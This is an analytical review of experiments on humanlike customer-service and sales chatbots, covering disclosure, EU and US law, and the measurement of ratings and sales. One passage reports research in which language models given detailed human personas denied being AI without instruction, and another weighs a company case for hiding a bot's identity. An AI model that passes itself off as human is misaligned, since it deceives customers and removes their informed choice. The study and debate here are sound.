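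According to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, the humanlike cues helped about as much when customers were told they were talking to a bot as when they weren't, so companies can be honest and still perform well. That holds for willingness, but the response rate for the disclosed humanlike bot was not clearly better than for the plain, undisclosed bot the company started with.

#### Reasons for caution

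The disclosure was unclear. In the sample calls, the bot said that it was an AI customer service agent and, moments later, "I am the dispatcher from YunYou Logistics." The Chinese phrase it used for an AI agent literally means "intelligent customer service", which is less blunt than "I am a robot". Some drivers may have missed the disclosure or thought that a person had taken over the call. If the "ums" made that mistake more likely, part of the gain with disclosure came from drivers mistaking the bot for a person. The call records can't settle this because they don't include whom drivers thought they were talking to.

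Xu and colleagues split willingness by strength and found that the cues mainly increased medium and weak interest. Only the version with fillers alone clearly raised strong interest, by about 3 points, and a person still had to call back to agree on a price.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to trust, because drivers gave the humanlike bot more information about themselves. The share who gave any personal information was 7.5 percentage points higher for the disclosed humanlike bot than for the control. Trust may well be the reason, but drivers who stay on the line longer also hear more questions, so a pleasant conversation would produce the same result even without more trust.

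The platform later adopted the cues. Among 572 drivers whom it called both before and after the change, the response rate rose by 6.8 points and willingness by 12.4. There was no comparison group, so a busier season could explain some of the increase.

The drivers aren't customers in the usual sense, because they supply the platform's service and the bot was offering them work. The researchers didn't measure satisfaction, so the experiment can't show whether drivers liked being called by a bot that used filler words like "um".

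Disclosure sharply reduced loan sales but did not change drivers' willingness, perhaps because the two groups were making different decisions. A driver can judge a load from its route and weight and settles the price with a person later, while a borrower deciding on a loan within 24 hours relies much more on what the caller says.

### Telling customers that people are behind the bot

A telecommunications company's chat agent greeted people as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", but employees stepped in during 60.8% of chats without the customers knowing. When the software was more than 95% confident that it understood a message, Lisa answered automatically. Otherwise an employee approved Lisa's suggested answer, edited it or wrote a new one.

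In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) tested what happened when the company told customers that employees were helping its chatbot, Lisa. Over two weeks in February 2019, they randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of the chat. One version said in the greeting that a "human colleague" would read the message if Lisa didn't know the answer. Another told customers when an employee stepped in. A third did both, and the fourth did neither.

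| What customers heard about the employees | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.12 | 0.74 |
| Notice in the greeting | 8.75 | 1.03 |
| Notice when an employee stepped in | 7.21 | 1.02 |
| Both notices | 8.90 | 1.26 |

Customers wrote longer messages with more complete sentences when the greeting included the notice. Gnewuch and colleagues think they wanted to make a good impression on whoever might read the messages. In an online repeat with 288 people, concern about the impression they made rose from 2.74 to between 3.51 and 3.66 on a seven-point scale.

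Scripted bots recognise keyword messages such as "wrong bill" more easily than polite paragraphs. The researchers argue that the change in writing style therefore gave staff more work, and they estimate that this raised the cost of human involvement by 38% to 70%.

The writing style can't be the whole reason. The notice that an employee had stepped in barely changed the length of messages, but it raised the number of employee replies as much as the notice in the greeting did. Customers who learned that a person had joined the chat may have kept asking questions.

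The researchers scored how far each chat had solved the customer's problem and found no difference between the versions. Chats with a notice lasted about a minute longer. There were no satisfaction ratings, but customers' wording was slightly more negative when the greeting mentioned the employees (p = 0.018). They may have resented talking to a bot when they knew people were available.

Lisa's customers knew from the start that they were writing to a machine, so the experiment doesn't test humanlike cues. It does show that believing a person is reading changes how people behave, even when they get the same service. This is a plausible reason why a bot that passes for human could sell more, since customers may feel ruder leaving halfway through a conversation with an employee than with a machine.

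### Disclosure and language models

Customers who already assume that the agent is a machine learn nothing new from disclosure, but 97% of the loan customers had not suspected it. If customers who already know don't react to disclosure, and the rest react as the loan customers did, the 80% fall in sales would shrink to about 16% (80 × 20 ÷ 97) in a setting where only 20% take the bot for a person. The real figure depends on the product, but the penalty should be much smaller in a website's chat window than on a cold call.

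*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for a political position. When the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, it shifted opinions by 13.1 points, practically the same as without disclosure. When it also disclosed that it was trying to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The experiment was about politics, not shopping, but a sales chatbot also has an aim it may not disclose. Customers may therefore respond more to learning that a chatbot is trying to sell them something than to learning that it is an AI.

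*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a field experiment on Javo, a language model that Tannenbaum's company trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to see Javo, another model or no agent. Both agents carried the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

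On 20 of the sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who wrote to Javo went on to buy, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to a person. Javo matched each shop's own staff at 1.8% of their cost per conversation, whereas the openly automated loan bot in 2019 sold about as well as the worst employees.

The comparison with staff counts only visitors who sent a message, so it leaves out those who saw the word "AI" and ignored the chat. Counting only completed calls to drivers has the same weakness. The 10.0% gain avoids this problem because it includes everyone who visited. However, no version of Javo hid that it was a machine, so the trial can't show how disclosure affected sales or whether a more humanlike Javo would have sold more.

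Language models also create a new problem for disclosure because they improvise their answers. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave models human personas and then asked whether they were human. Models with a 200-word persona description admitted to being an AI less often than models with a short one. The drop was largest in role-play, even when the instructions didn't mention how to answer such questions. A company that writes a detailed persona for its bot may therefore find that the bot lies about being an AI without being told to. A fixed notice in the chat window is safer than relying on the model to say it is an AI.

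Companies could also try to make disclosure more acceptable by explaining why they use AI. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment with language-model phone agents to test whether adding one sentence of explanation reduces hang-ups.

### The argument over deception

The argument for hiding that the agent is a bot is that customers lose nothing by it. The loan bot was as competent as the best employees, so customers who rejected it acted on prejudice and missed an offer they would otherwise have accepted. In Phys.org's *Artificial intelligence can improve sales by four times* (2019), Luo adds that bots save customers hassle and can make products cheaper by reducing labour costs. Leeuwis advises companies to reveal the bot only after the customer has decided.

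This argument mistakenly treats every sale as a benefit to the buyer. Some people who took out another loan under a 24-hour deadline would have been better off without it, and the sales figures can't show how many. Customers also thought the undisclosed bot was more empathetic, which was false of a scripted program, and a sympathetic voice is most persuasive when the customer thinks the sympathy is real.

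The disagreement is over whether customers need a good reason for not wanting to deal with a machine. People who judge a sale only by its results can say that equally good service at a lower price does no harm. But shoppers often refuse brands and salespeople for trivial reasons, and companies don't normally get to overrule them by hiding who they are. If customers don't need a good reason, the 56% who hung up were using information to make a choice, not making an error that the company should prevent, and the undisclosed version took that choice away.

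Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. Gnewuch and colleagues asked participants whether they would want to know about people working behind a bot, and participants said they would feel fooled and trust the company less if they found out later. Customers probably mind at least as much when a supposed employee turns out to be a program. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took a sales call from "Daniel" and needed several minutes to realise that Daniel was an AI. Such a discovery might do more harm to a company that hopes to keep a customer for years than to one that sells a single loan.

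Disclosure can help when the bot does badly. In an earlier experiment that Gnewuch and colleagues summarise, Mozafari and colleagues (2022) found that disclosure made customers less likely to stay with the company when the service was critical, but more likely to stay after a service failure. The "just a bot" message in the camera experiments helped Jamie in a similar way.

Humanlike cues may still deceive customers after disclosure. A bot's "um", for example, imitates a hesitation that isn't happening. Defenders can compare such cues to background music in a shop, which influences customers without misinforming them. But if people respond to the cues out of habit, knowing that the caller is a machine won't protect them from the influence. The political experiment supports this worry, since learning that the bot was an AI did not make its arguments less persuasive. Disclosure may therefore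 do little beyond preventing a lie about who is talking.

### What the law allows

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as reducing the risk of deception and manipulation.

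Disclosure isn't required when it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, given the circumstances, that they are dealing with a machine. A chat window labelled "Customer Service Chatbot" with a picture of a robot might qualify for this exception, but a bot called David with a photograph of a man almost certainly wouldn't. Makers can therefore rely on the exception less as their bots become more humanlike.

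The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems that summer, but the law firm Goodwin's client note *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendments left the transparency duties in place. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* describes a grace period until 2 December 2026 that covered only the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market.

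The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that the duty to disclose falls on the provider, generally whoever develops the system or puts its own name on it. A shop that uses another firm's bot unchanged is normally a "deployer", so this rule applies to its supplier.

The International Franchise Association points out that the United States has no single federal law on disclosure in customer service, and state rules differ. California's 2018 "BOT bill" targets people who use bots online to mislead others about the bot's artificial identity in order to make a sale. According to Aissist, which sells AI customer service agents, Maine and Utah prohibit chatbots from pretending to be human where that could mislead customers, and California's AB 1609 will ban this for large businesses from 2027. Automated sales calls to Americans also need prior consent.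 A vendor's summary cannot replace the statutes, which differ in whom they cover and what counts as misleading.

Under the European rule, a company could probably use these versions of the bots today:

| Experiment | Versions allowed | Versions not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan calls | Disclosure before the conversation | No disclosure; disclosure at the end or after the decision |
| Truck drivers | Disclosure alone; disclosure with interjections and fillers | The control bot and the three humanlike versions without disclosure |
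| Used clothing | Versions that opened as an "automated service bot", including those with the joke or the delay | Versions with a human name and no disclosure |
| "Lisa" the chatbot | All four | None |
| Shopping websites | Javo and the other AI agent | None |

The truck-driver entry is generous, because a bot that introduces itself as an AI and then as the dispatcher may not give clear notice. Lisa's employees could stay hidden under this rule, since it covers machines that people might mistake for humans but not humans they might mistake for machines.

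A Twilio survey quoted by Aissist suggests that customers don't always notice when a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. In the survey, 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22% of consumers said it does. Some brands may be exaggerating, but customers may also skip the greeting to get to their question.

The 5.5 points that the humanlike freight bot lost through disclosure matter little to a European company, because the company can't use the undisclosed version. It has to choose between a plain bot and a humanlike one, both of which disclose that they are machines. Among drivers, the humanlike bot did better by 12.9 points on response (1.8 + 11.1) and by 14.2 points on willingness. It may not need a human name, since people in Schanke's research liked an obviously automated one better.

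## Whether ratings and sales records can measure the effect

Star ratings and sales can lead a company to choose the wrong bot when it compares a plain one with a humanlike one, both openly automated. Most customers never rate the service, and a friendlier bot can change which customers stay long enough to rate it or buy anything.

### Customers who don't leave a rating

Customers of the phone company rated 7.5% of their chat sessions and gave an average of 2.16 stars. If everyone else would have given one star, or everyone else five, the true average would be:

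Lowest = 0.075 × 2.16 + 0.925 × 1 = 1.09

Highest = 0.075 × 2.16 + 0.925 × 5 = 4.79

At Taobao, customers rated 17% of chats, with an average of 3.57 stars. The average for all chats could be anywhere from 1.44, if every unrated chat would have received one star, to 4.76, if every one would have received five. That range is 3.3 stars wide, compared with 3.7 at a response rate less than half as high. The extremes are implausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the customers who didn't leave ratings.

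Customers who left no rating probably differ from those who did. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.77 for the Taobao ratings. The largest possible with the same average is 1.92, which would occur if everyone chose one star or five. At least four-fifths of the raters must have given one of those two ratings. Customers who thought the service was all right may have closed the window without rating it.

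For a comparison between two kinds of service, the question is whether silent customers would have preferred the same one as the raters. In the chats that Taobao's AI finished alone, ratings were 0.86 points lower than in matched human chats, but customers rated only 15.6% of the chats in that comparison. If they rated both kinds equally often, the difference among all customers is:

Overall difference = 0.156 × (−0.86) + 0.844 × *d*

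If customers who left no rating liked the AI 0.16 stars better than a worker, the AI would have done no harm on average. That is plausible, since the AI chats took half the time. The low ratings are still evidence that customers care about more than getting the problem solved, but weaker evidence than the 0.86-star gap suggests.

Upset customers seem more likely to leave ratings. In the comparison for customers who had become upset with the AI, customers rated 23% of chats, against 15% to 17% in the other three comparisons. Half the chats in that comparison were matched human chats, so the rate among the upset customers was probably even higher.

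Researchers can try to correct for missing ratings by giving more weight to ratings from groups that rarely rate. If one in ten customers on a computer leaves a rating and one in twenty on a phone, each phone rating counts twice as much as a computer rating. Tannenbaum planned this correction for the shopping sites, where about one in ten of the people who chatted gave a rating. It works only if raters and non-raters with the same recorded characteristics were equally satisfied. They may not have been, because companies don't record everything that could affect both satisfaction and the decision to rate, such as a grudge against the company.

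### Using a second equation for who rates

Crolic and colleagues tried to correct for unrecorded differences too. Alongside their equation for satisfaction, they estimated one for who leaves a rating, with a coefficient on every term:

Tendency to rate = name uses + anger + recognition + number of messages + type of request + *u*

A customer leaves a rating if their tendency to rate is high enough. The error in that tendency, *u*, and the error in the satisfaction equation, *e*, stand for everything missing from the records, such as temperament. If customers who complain easily are more likely to rate, a high *u* tends to go with a low *e*. This negative correlation makes the ratings understate how satisfied customers were.

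Customers who don't leave ratings don't reveal their satisfaction, so the correlation between satisfaction and leaving a rating has to be estimated by comparing groups with different response rates. When nearly everyone in a group leaves a rating, the raters are typical of the group, but when few do, the raters are unusual. If two groups were equally satisfied to begin with and the one with fewer raters gives lower ratings, its raters must be less satisfied than its other customers.

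This needs a variable that affects whether people rate but not how satisfied they are. The researchers used the type of request, which the chatbot's software had already recorded. Putting average values into their first equation gives the share of customers who would leave a rating:

| Type of request | Predicted share who rate |
|---|---|
| Feedback | 92% |
| Frequently asked questions | 21% |
| Questions and answers | 7% |
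| General dialogue | 6% |
| Links | 4% |

The type of request clearly affects whether people rate, but it probably affects their satisfaction too. A scripted bot should do best on frequently asked questions, because the answers are already written, so customers who ask them are probably happier than those with unusual problems. These customers also rate three times as often as most others. Together, these differences alone would produce higher ratings in groups where more people rate, the pattern that the method attributes to unhappy people being more eager to rate.

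The estimated correlation was −0.49, which is large. With average values in the satisfaction equation, the mean is about 3.0 stars for all sessions, compared with 2.16 for the rated ones. If the estimate is right, the recorded ratings understate the typical customer's satisfaction by almost a star. If part of the −0.49 comes from easy questions, the gap is smaller.

The correction's equation for leaving a rating also has no term for name use and anger together, even though the paper's result concerns angry customers who typed the bot's name. If angry customers who type the name are especially likely to leave a one-star rating, the model cannot account for it.

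A company could create a much better variable by randomly choosing which customers get a prominent rating request or a next-day reminder. The prompts would change how many people rate, and because they are assigned at random, they would be unrelated to how well the chat went.

Even when bots are randomly assigned, the customers who leave ratings may differ between them, because humanlike cues can affect who rates. In the phone company's equation, five extra messages raise the predicted share of general dialogue chats that get a rating from 5.8% to 8.0%. The most humanlike bot in the six-country experiment got people to write more, so a bot like that could collect ratings from a different mix of customers than a plain one, even if it changed nobody's opinion.

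### Customers who leave the chat early

Sales records cover everyone, but researchers can still go wrong by comparing only the customers who stayed to the end. In this made-up trial, some customers stay with the humanlike bot who would have left the plain one:

| | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|
| Customers assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stayed to the end | 400 | 500 |
| Bought | 80 | 90 |
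| Bought, as a share of those who stayed | 20% | 18% |
| Bought, as a share of those assigned | 8% | 9% |
| Satisfied, of those who stayed | 240 (60%) | 280 (56%) |

The humanlike bot sold more, but its purchase rate looks worse among customers who stayed in the chat. This is because it kept hesitant people in the chat, who bought less often than the rest but more often than if they had left. Dividing sales by the number of customers assigned to each bot gives the right answer, because random assignment made those two groups alike, but not the groups who stayed. Luo and colleagues used this method, called intention-to-treat analysis, when they counted the loan customers who hung up.

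Satisfaction is harder, because customers who leave early have no score to include. Trimming bounds give a range instead. The method assumes that the cues kept some people in the chat and drove nobody away. In that case, 100 of the 500 who stayed with the humanlike bot did so only because of the cues, and the other 400 are comparable with the 400 who stayed with the plain one. Nobody knows which 100 to remove, so the method tries both extremes:

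- If all 100 were satisfied, 180 of the remaining 400 were (45%), which is 15 points worse than the plain bot.
- If none of the 100 were satisfied, 280 of the remaining 400 were (70%), which is 10 points better.

The simple comparison gives a drop of 4 points, but the true effect on the 400 could be anywhere from −15 to +10. The assumption can also fail if a bot keeps some customers and loses others. In the women's health trial, typing bubbles and delays lowered the share of people who reached the end, and a bot that combined those with a good joke might have both effects.

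Schanke and colleagues avoided this mistake by dividing by all customers at each step when they examined how far sellers got with the clothing bot. With the plain bot, 9.3% gave the size of their box, 4.7% gave their address and 2.3% gave their legal name. With all three humanlike cues, about 16% gave each of these. The percentages fit groups of 43 and 44 people, slightly more than the conversion rates suggest, so the counts were probably four, two and one for the plain bot and seven at every step for the humanlike bot. Among only those who gave a box size, half of the plain bot's customers and all of the humanlike bot's customers would have gone on to give an address. That would look like strong evidence of trust, but it would rest on 11 people in groups that were no longer randomized.

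There is an exception when the feature being tested can't affect who starts a chat. Tannenbaum used it to compare two AI agents. Visitors saw an identical chat button and greeting, and 8.07% wrote to one agent and 8.06% to the other. The models couldn't have affected who wrote, because neither had written anything before a visitor's first message. The same argument would also work for a trial of a joke told halfway through the chat, as long as the trial counted everybody who had started, but not for a trial of a name or portrait on the chat button, which visitors see before they decide whether to write.

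The argument also fails for Javo and the human staff, since their chat windows looked different. Over the whole study, 8.07% of visitors wrote to Javo and 5.80% to human chat, though the human chat figure comes from only 20 of the 100 sites. If the gap was the same on those 20 during staffed hours, trimming would remove 28% of the people who wrote to Javo. Only 11.26% of all the people who wrote to Javo bought anything, so the buying rate among those left after trimming could be anything from 0% to 15.7%, compared with 11.20% among people who wrote to the staff. A tie between the two groups of chatters is therefore weak evidence that Javo and the staff were equally good at selling to the same people.

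### How many customers a trial needs

Small gains in conversion take a surprising number of customers to detect. A common rule gives the number needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

Customers per version ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average conversion rate of the two versions and *d* is the true difference between them. At an average of 8%, about the rate in the clothing experiment, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,900 customers per version (16 × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 0.02²), and detecting a 5-point gain takes about 470. If 8% is the plain bot's rate instead of the average, these numbers rise to about 3,200 and 590.

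The clothing experiment's comparison of no cues with three cues could reliably detect only gains of about 16 points or more. The repeat, with roughly 270 people per version, could reliably detect a gain of 6 or 7 points.

Calculating the sales rate over everyone assigned to a version makes an effect harder to detect when most people ignore the bot. Tannenbaum planned on 8% of visitors writing to the agent, 8% of those buying, and 2.2% of all visitors buying. If a joke raises sales among chatters by 2 percentage points, sales among all visitors rise by only 0.16 points. Detecting that takes about 134,000 visitors per version. Comparing only the chatters would take about 37,000, but the comparison is valid only if the joke can't change who starts a chat.

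#### Why small trials exaggerate

Suppose giving a bot a name raises conversion by 2 percentage points, and many companies test this on 270 customers per version. The standard error is about 2.3 points, so a result is statistically significant only if the estimated gain is above about 4.5 points. About one trial in seven will exceed that by chance, and the average estimate in those trials will be 5.7 points, almost three times the true effect. If researchers and journals mostly publish significant results, most published estimates will be too high.

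The clothing retailer's repeat trial found a gain of about 5 points (p = 0.046). That result is consistent with a true gain of 5 points, but also with a true gain of 2 points that looked larger by chance. A company planning its own test should allow for the smaller gain.

Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive or Neutral?*, report an even more fragile result from a field experiment on Tern, a travel-planning website with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told the model to be enthusiastic, like a charming hotel concierge, told it to be neutral and expressionless, or gave it no instruction about tone.

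| Tone | Users who chatted | Subscribed |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 86 | 13 (15.1%) |
| Neutral | 105 | 15 (14.3%) |
| No instruction | 91 | 5 (5.5%) |

The enthusiastic bot did significantly better than the one with no instruction (p = 0.042), but one more subscriber in the last row would have raised the p-value to about 0.07. Two opposite tones also did equally well and both beat the default, which is strange and suggests that the default group just happened to contain few subscribers.

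The comparison most relevant to humanlike design is between the enthusiastic and neutral bots, whose results differ by less than a point. The article reports a p-value of 0.024 for this difference, but that must be a mistake, because the confidence interval beside it, from −0.87 to 0.74, implies a p-value of about 0.87. So the trial provides no evidence that an enthusiastic bot sells more than a neutral one, though with so few users it could have missed a large effect.

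### Several cues at once

Even a large trial may not show a company which chatbot features to use if it changes several at once. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment on Agnes AI, a language-model service, that compared a warm, empathetic, engaging persona with a concise, neutral one. Any difference in how much customers used the service could come from the warmth or from the longer replies. The research institute NIM assigned 1,000 people in Germany to a "friend-like" shopping chatbot or a typical sales assistant, both selling the same raincoat. The friend-like bot had both supportive language and its own avatar, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from that of the avatar.

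The clothing retailer's repeat has the same limit, because it tested only social presence, which is a bundle of cues. In the first experiment, this bundle had no clear effect, and most of the overall effect was attributed to the joke. The repeat had no joke and still found an effect of about 5 points. The two results are compatible because both are imprecise, but the repeat makes it harder to argue that the joke caused the entire effect.

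A made-up example shows what a company can lose by testing a bundle. Suppose these are the true conversion rates:

| | No joke | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| No human name | 8% | 13% |
| Human name | 6% | 11% |

A company that compares the plain bot with one that has both a name and a joke finds a gain of 3 points and adopts both features. It would have done better with the joke alone, because the name reduces the gain by 2 points.

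A factorial design avoids this by running all four versions, as in the table. Half of all customers see the joke and half see the name, so each customer counts in both tests. The company needs about 5,800 customers in total to detect a 2-point effect of either feature, compared with 8,700 if it used separate groups for the plain bot, the name and the joke.

The saving in sample size doesn't extend to testing combinations of cues. Testing whether the joke works better with a name than without one means comparing two differences, each measured on half the customers. Detecting a 2-point gap between them takes four times as many people, about 23,000. Companies may still want to test combinations, because the effects of cues don't always add together. In the freight experiment by Xu and colleagues, fillers alone made more drivers willing to take a load than fillers and interjections together.

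Schanke and colleagues compare counting cues to combination therapy, in which doctors treat one disease with several drugs. The analogy would be more convincing if each cue had first worked by itself, as doctors normally expect of drugs. When the researchers tested whether more cues made the bot seem more human, each cue added about 0.6 points on a six-point scale, but the test had 19 volunteers and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

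### Satisfaction and purchases

Humanlike design could raise sales and lower satisfaction, so a company needs both measures from the same customers. The field experiments usually have one or the other:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Sales or similar | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schanke and colleagues | Humanlike cues | Completed sales | Not measured among customers |
| Xu and colleagues | Humanlike speech and disclosure | Willingness to take a load | Not measured |
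| Jirpongopas and colleagues | Tone | Subscriptions | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | AI or human workers | Not measured | Star ratings |
| Tannenbaum | AI, human staff or no agent | Purchases | Star ratings |

Only Tannenbaum measured both ratings and sales, and that trial didn't vary the humanlike cues. Javo and the human staff also scored almost the same on both measures, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43, so the results can't show whether ratings and sales ever diverge. Only paid online workers, not customers selling clothes, rated Schanke and colleagues' bots, and just 52 of them took part in the disclosure test.

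*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer, although it was an online experiment rather than a trial in a working shop. The 2,012 participants chose a book, some of them after chatting with a language model. Satisfaction differed only modestly between the versions. People were about equally confident that their book suited them, which the researchers take as a sign that persuasion didn't make the choice feel worse. But they asked just after the choice, before anyone could have read the book. A rating at the end of a sales chat can show whether the conversation was pleasant, but not whether the customer later regrets the purchase.

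Customers' later behaviour is a better guide than their ratings or initial purchases. Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations from sales and found that Javo's customers returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% without an agent. If a humanlike bot sold more by charming people into buying things they didn't want, the return rate should be higher, even if customers rated the bot highly.

In their first camera experiment, Crolic and colleagues measured satisfaction by averaging star ratings for overall satisfaction, customer service, problem resolution, speed and helpfulness. People's answers to the five questions were closely correlated (a reliability score of 0.95 out of 1). Because the plain and humanlike bots did the same job, angry people's lower ratings for Jamie, the humanlike bot, probably reflect a general feeling about the company or the bot rather than five separate judgments.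 That feeling may matter to the company, but a low rating for problem resolution doesn't show that the bot did less to solve the problem.

To weigh sales against ratings, a company has to know how much future profit it loses when ratings fall. Suppose a humanlike bot raises conversion by one percentage point among 10,000 customers, and each of the 100 extra sales earns $20, for an immediate gain of $2,000. If each customer who leaves for good costs the company $50 in future profit, driving away 40 of the 10,000 cancels the gain. A drop of a tenth of a star might mean 40 lost customers or none, and the company can't learn which from a trial that ends with the chat.

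### A trial that could answer the question

A company that handles many complaints and some sales could settle much of this with an experiment. It would randomly assign each customer to one of four chatbot versions on first contact, before the chat window shows a name or a face. The versions would vary identity (a human name and portrait) separately from manner (casual wording and a joke), and all four would say that the agent is a machine.

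The company would need to identify angry customers before the bot could affect their mood, so it couldn't use an anger score based on the whole chat. An open complaint on the account or a reason for contact chosen from a menu would be a cruder measure, but the bot couldn't have influenced it.

The company would record purchases, refunds and repeat contacts over the next few months for every customer assigned to a version. It would also ask for ratings and choose at random who gets a second request. It would still need to report each version's response rate and any difference between the versions.

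Ratings from angry customers would limit the size of the trial. To detect the half-star penalty from the camera experiment, with ratings as varied as Taobao's, the company would need:

Ratings per group ≈ 16 × 1.77² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 200

If 7.5% of customers leave a rating and 20% are angry, detecting a half-star penalty among angry customers would take about 13,400 customers who get a chatbot with a human name and portrait and the same number who get one without. The phone company handled that many chats in about three weeks. The true penalty is probably smaller, and detecting a quarter-star penalty would take four times as many customers, or about 12 weeks.

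## Which humanlike cues matter, and for whom

Until somebody runs that trial, a company has to choose its cues based on experiments that each tested one or two, with different participants and different outcomes. The laboratory and online experiments are more useful for explaining why a cue works than for predicting its effect on ratings or sales, because their participants weren't real customers.

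People seem to judge how human a chatbot is mainly by how the conversation goes. In a preliminary study for *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes and then described what made it feel human or not. The flow of the conversation came up in 32.1% of answers, how well the bot understood the user's point of view in 24.4% and its reply speed in 22.5%. Fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned warmth, morality or consciousness. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers into categories and two researchers who sorted a sample by hand often disagreed.

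How well a conversation flows and how well the bot understands the customer depend at least as much on what the bot can do as on its styling. A bot that understands the request may seem more human even without added cues, which makes it harder to separate the benefits of humanlike cues from the benefits of solving the problem.

### Tone

Jirpongopas and colleagues ran their travel-planning experiment from November 2024 to April 2025, recording both subscriptions and how the 282 users wrote to the bot.

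Users of the enthusiastic version wrote prompts about 11 words longer than users of the neutral version or the one with no instruction about tone did (the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2 to 20 words). They didn't send more prompts; the median user in every group sent two. Longer prompts may help a travel-planning bot by giving it useful details, such as that the user is vegetarian. But customers of Lisa, the telecommunications bot, wrote longer messages when they thought an employee might read them, and the company's staff ended up with more work.

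Sales followed a different pattern. The version with no instruction sold the fewest subscriptions, well behind even the expressionless bot. GPT-4o is fairly friendly by default, so this version should have landed between the other two if warmth drove sales.

Jirpongopas and colleagues recommend giving the model an explicit tone, whether warm or neutral. That could be right if any instruction makes the replies more consistent, but chance is the simpler explanation. About 20% of users in each group clicked on a link to a restaurant or sight, which is how the site earns money. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a warm tone gets people to write more, but doesn't show that it gets them to pay.

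The laboratory evidence that Jirpongopas and colleagues summarise is mixed. In three experiments by Kull, Romero and Monahan (2021), a warm opening message from a chatbot made people feel closer to the brand, especially if they already felt neutral or positive about it. Few customers on a complaint line feel that way about the brand. Li, Chan and Kim (2019) found that emoticons made human service employees seem warmer but less competent.

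### Small talk

Language models let companies add small talk to a chatbot at almost no cost. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of small talk in four scenario experiments. In the first, 386 people read a conversation with an AI sales or service representative. Average satisfaction was 4.91 with small talk and 5.79 without it. In the second, set in an online shop, it was 5.27 with small talk and 5.90 without. People also found the conversation with small talk more awkward (3.35 against 2.05) and further from what they had expected (4.04 against 2.57).

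Dharmaputri and colleagues call this an expectancy violation, but it differs from the one in the camera experiments, where the service fell short. In the small-talk experiments, people expected a machine to get on with the job, and it chatted instead. Warning people that the bot isn't very capable should reduce their disappointment with bad service but not their surprise at small talk. That surprise should also fade as people get used to language models, whereas the disappointment probably won't.

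In the third experiment, participants earned ten points that they believed were worth money and decided how many to give to the AI. On average, they gave 5.40 after small talk and 6.03 without it. The reported p-value of 0.022 is for a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.04, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ratings.

The fourth experiment compared small talk that was relevant to the customer's goal with small talk that wasn't. A bot selling coffee machines, for example, might ask how the customer likes their coffee or talk about the flu season. Satisfaction was 4.92 with relevant small talk and 3.69 with irrelevant. The experiment didn't include a bot that made no small talk, so it isn't clear that relevant small talk is better than none. The bot with relevant small talk scored almost a point below the businesslike bots in the first two experiments,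 although the scenarios differed.

The clothing retailer's joke seems to have helped sales, perhaps because it filled a pause and so didn't hold anybody up.

### Expressed emotion

Some bots write that they are "delighted" to help. *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) found that bots that express positive emotion don't get better evaluations on average, although human employees who express it generally do.

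Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) describes the three laboratory experiments. In the first, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order, from either a human agent or a bot, each of which was either neutral or cheerful. Cheerfulness improved the human agent's ratings but had no detectable effect on the bot's. With about 39 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the bot's cheerfulness.

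In the second experiment, 88 people chatted with a bot about an imagined textbook return. Those who wanted a friendly relationship with a service agent rated the cheerful bot higher, while those who wanted only a transaction rated it lower. The researchers asked about these preferences after the chat, so a pleasant or irritating conversation could have influenced the answers.

A third experiment, with 177 students, examined why. Han and colleagues argue that a bot's cheerfulness makes people more cheerful but also clashes with their belief that machines have no feelings. Han told Delve in *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don't Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service* that the two effects "cancel each other out".

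The travel-planning experiment does not support the contagion half of this argument. Users of the neutral bot used more positive-emotion words than users of the enthusiastic one (p = 0.02), the opposite of what contagion would produce. But Jirpongopas and colleagues compared 28 categories of words, so the difference may be due to chance.

The other half may be out of date. According to McGill's *Bots with feelings*, the researchers ran the experiments in 2019 and 2020, when few customers had used a fluent chatbot. In the 2024 ten-country study, 78% of people rated GPT-4o as at least somewhat empathetic when asked. If customers no longer assume that a machine can't express feelings, a chatbot's cheerfulness should clash less with their expectations, and repeating the experiments with a current model might show a small benefit.

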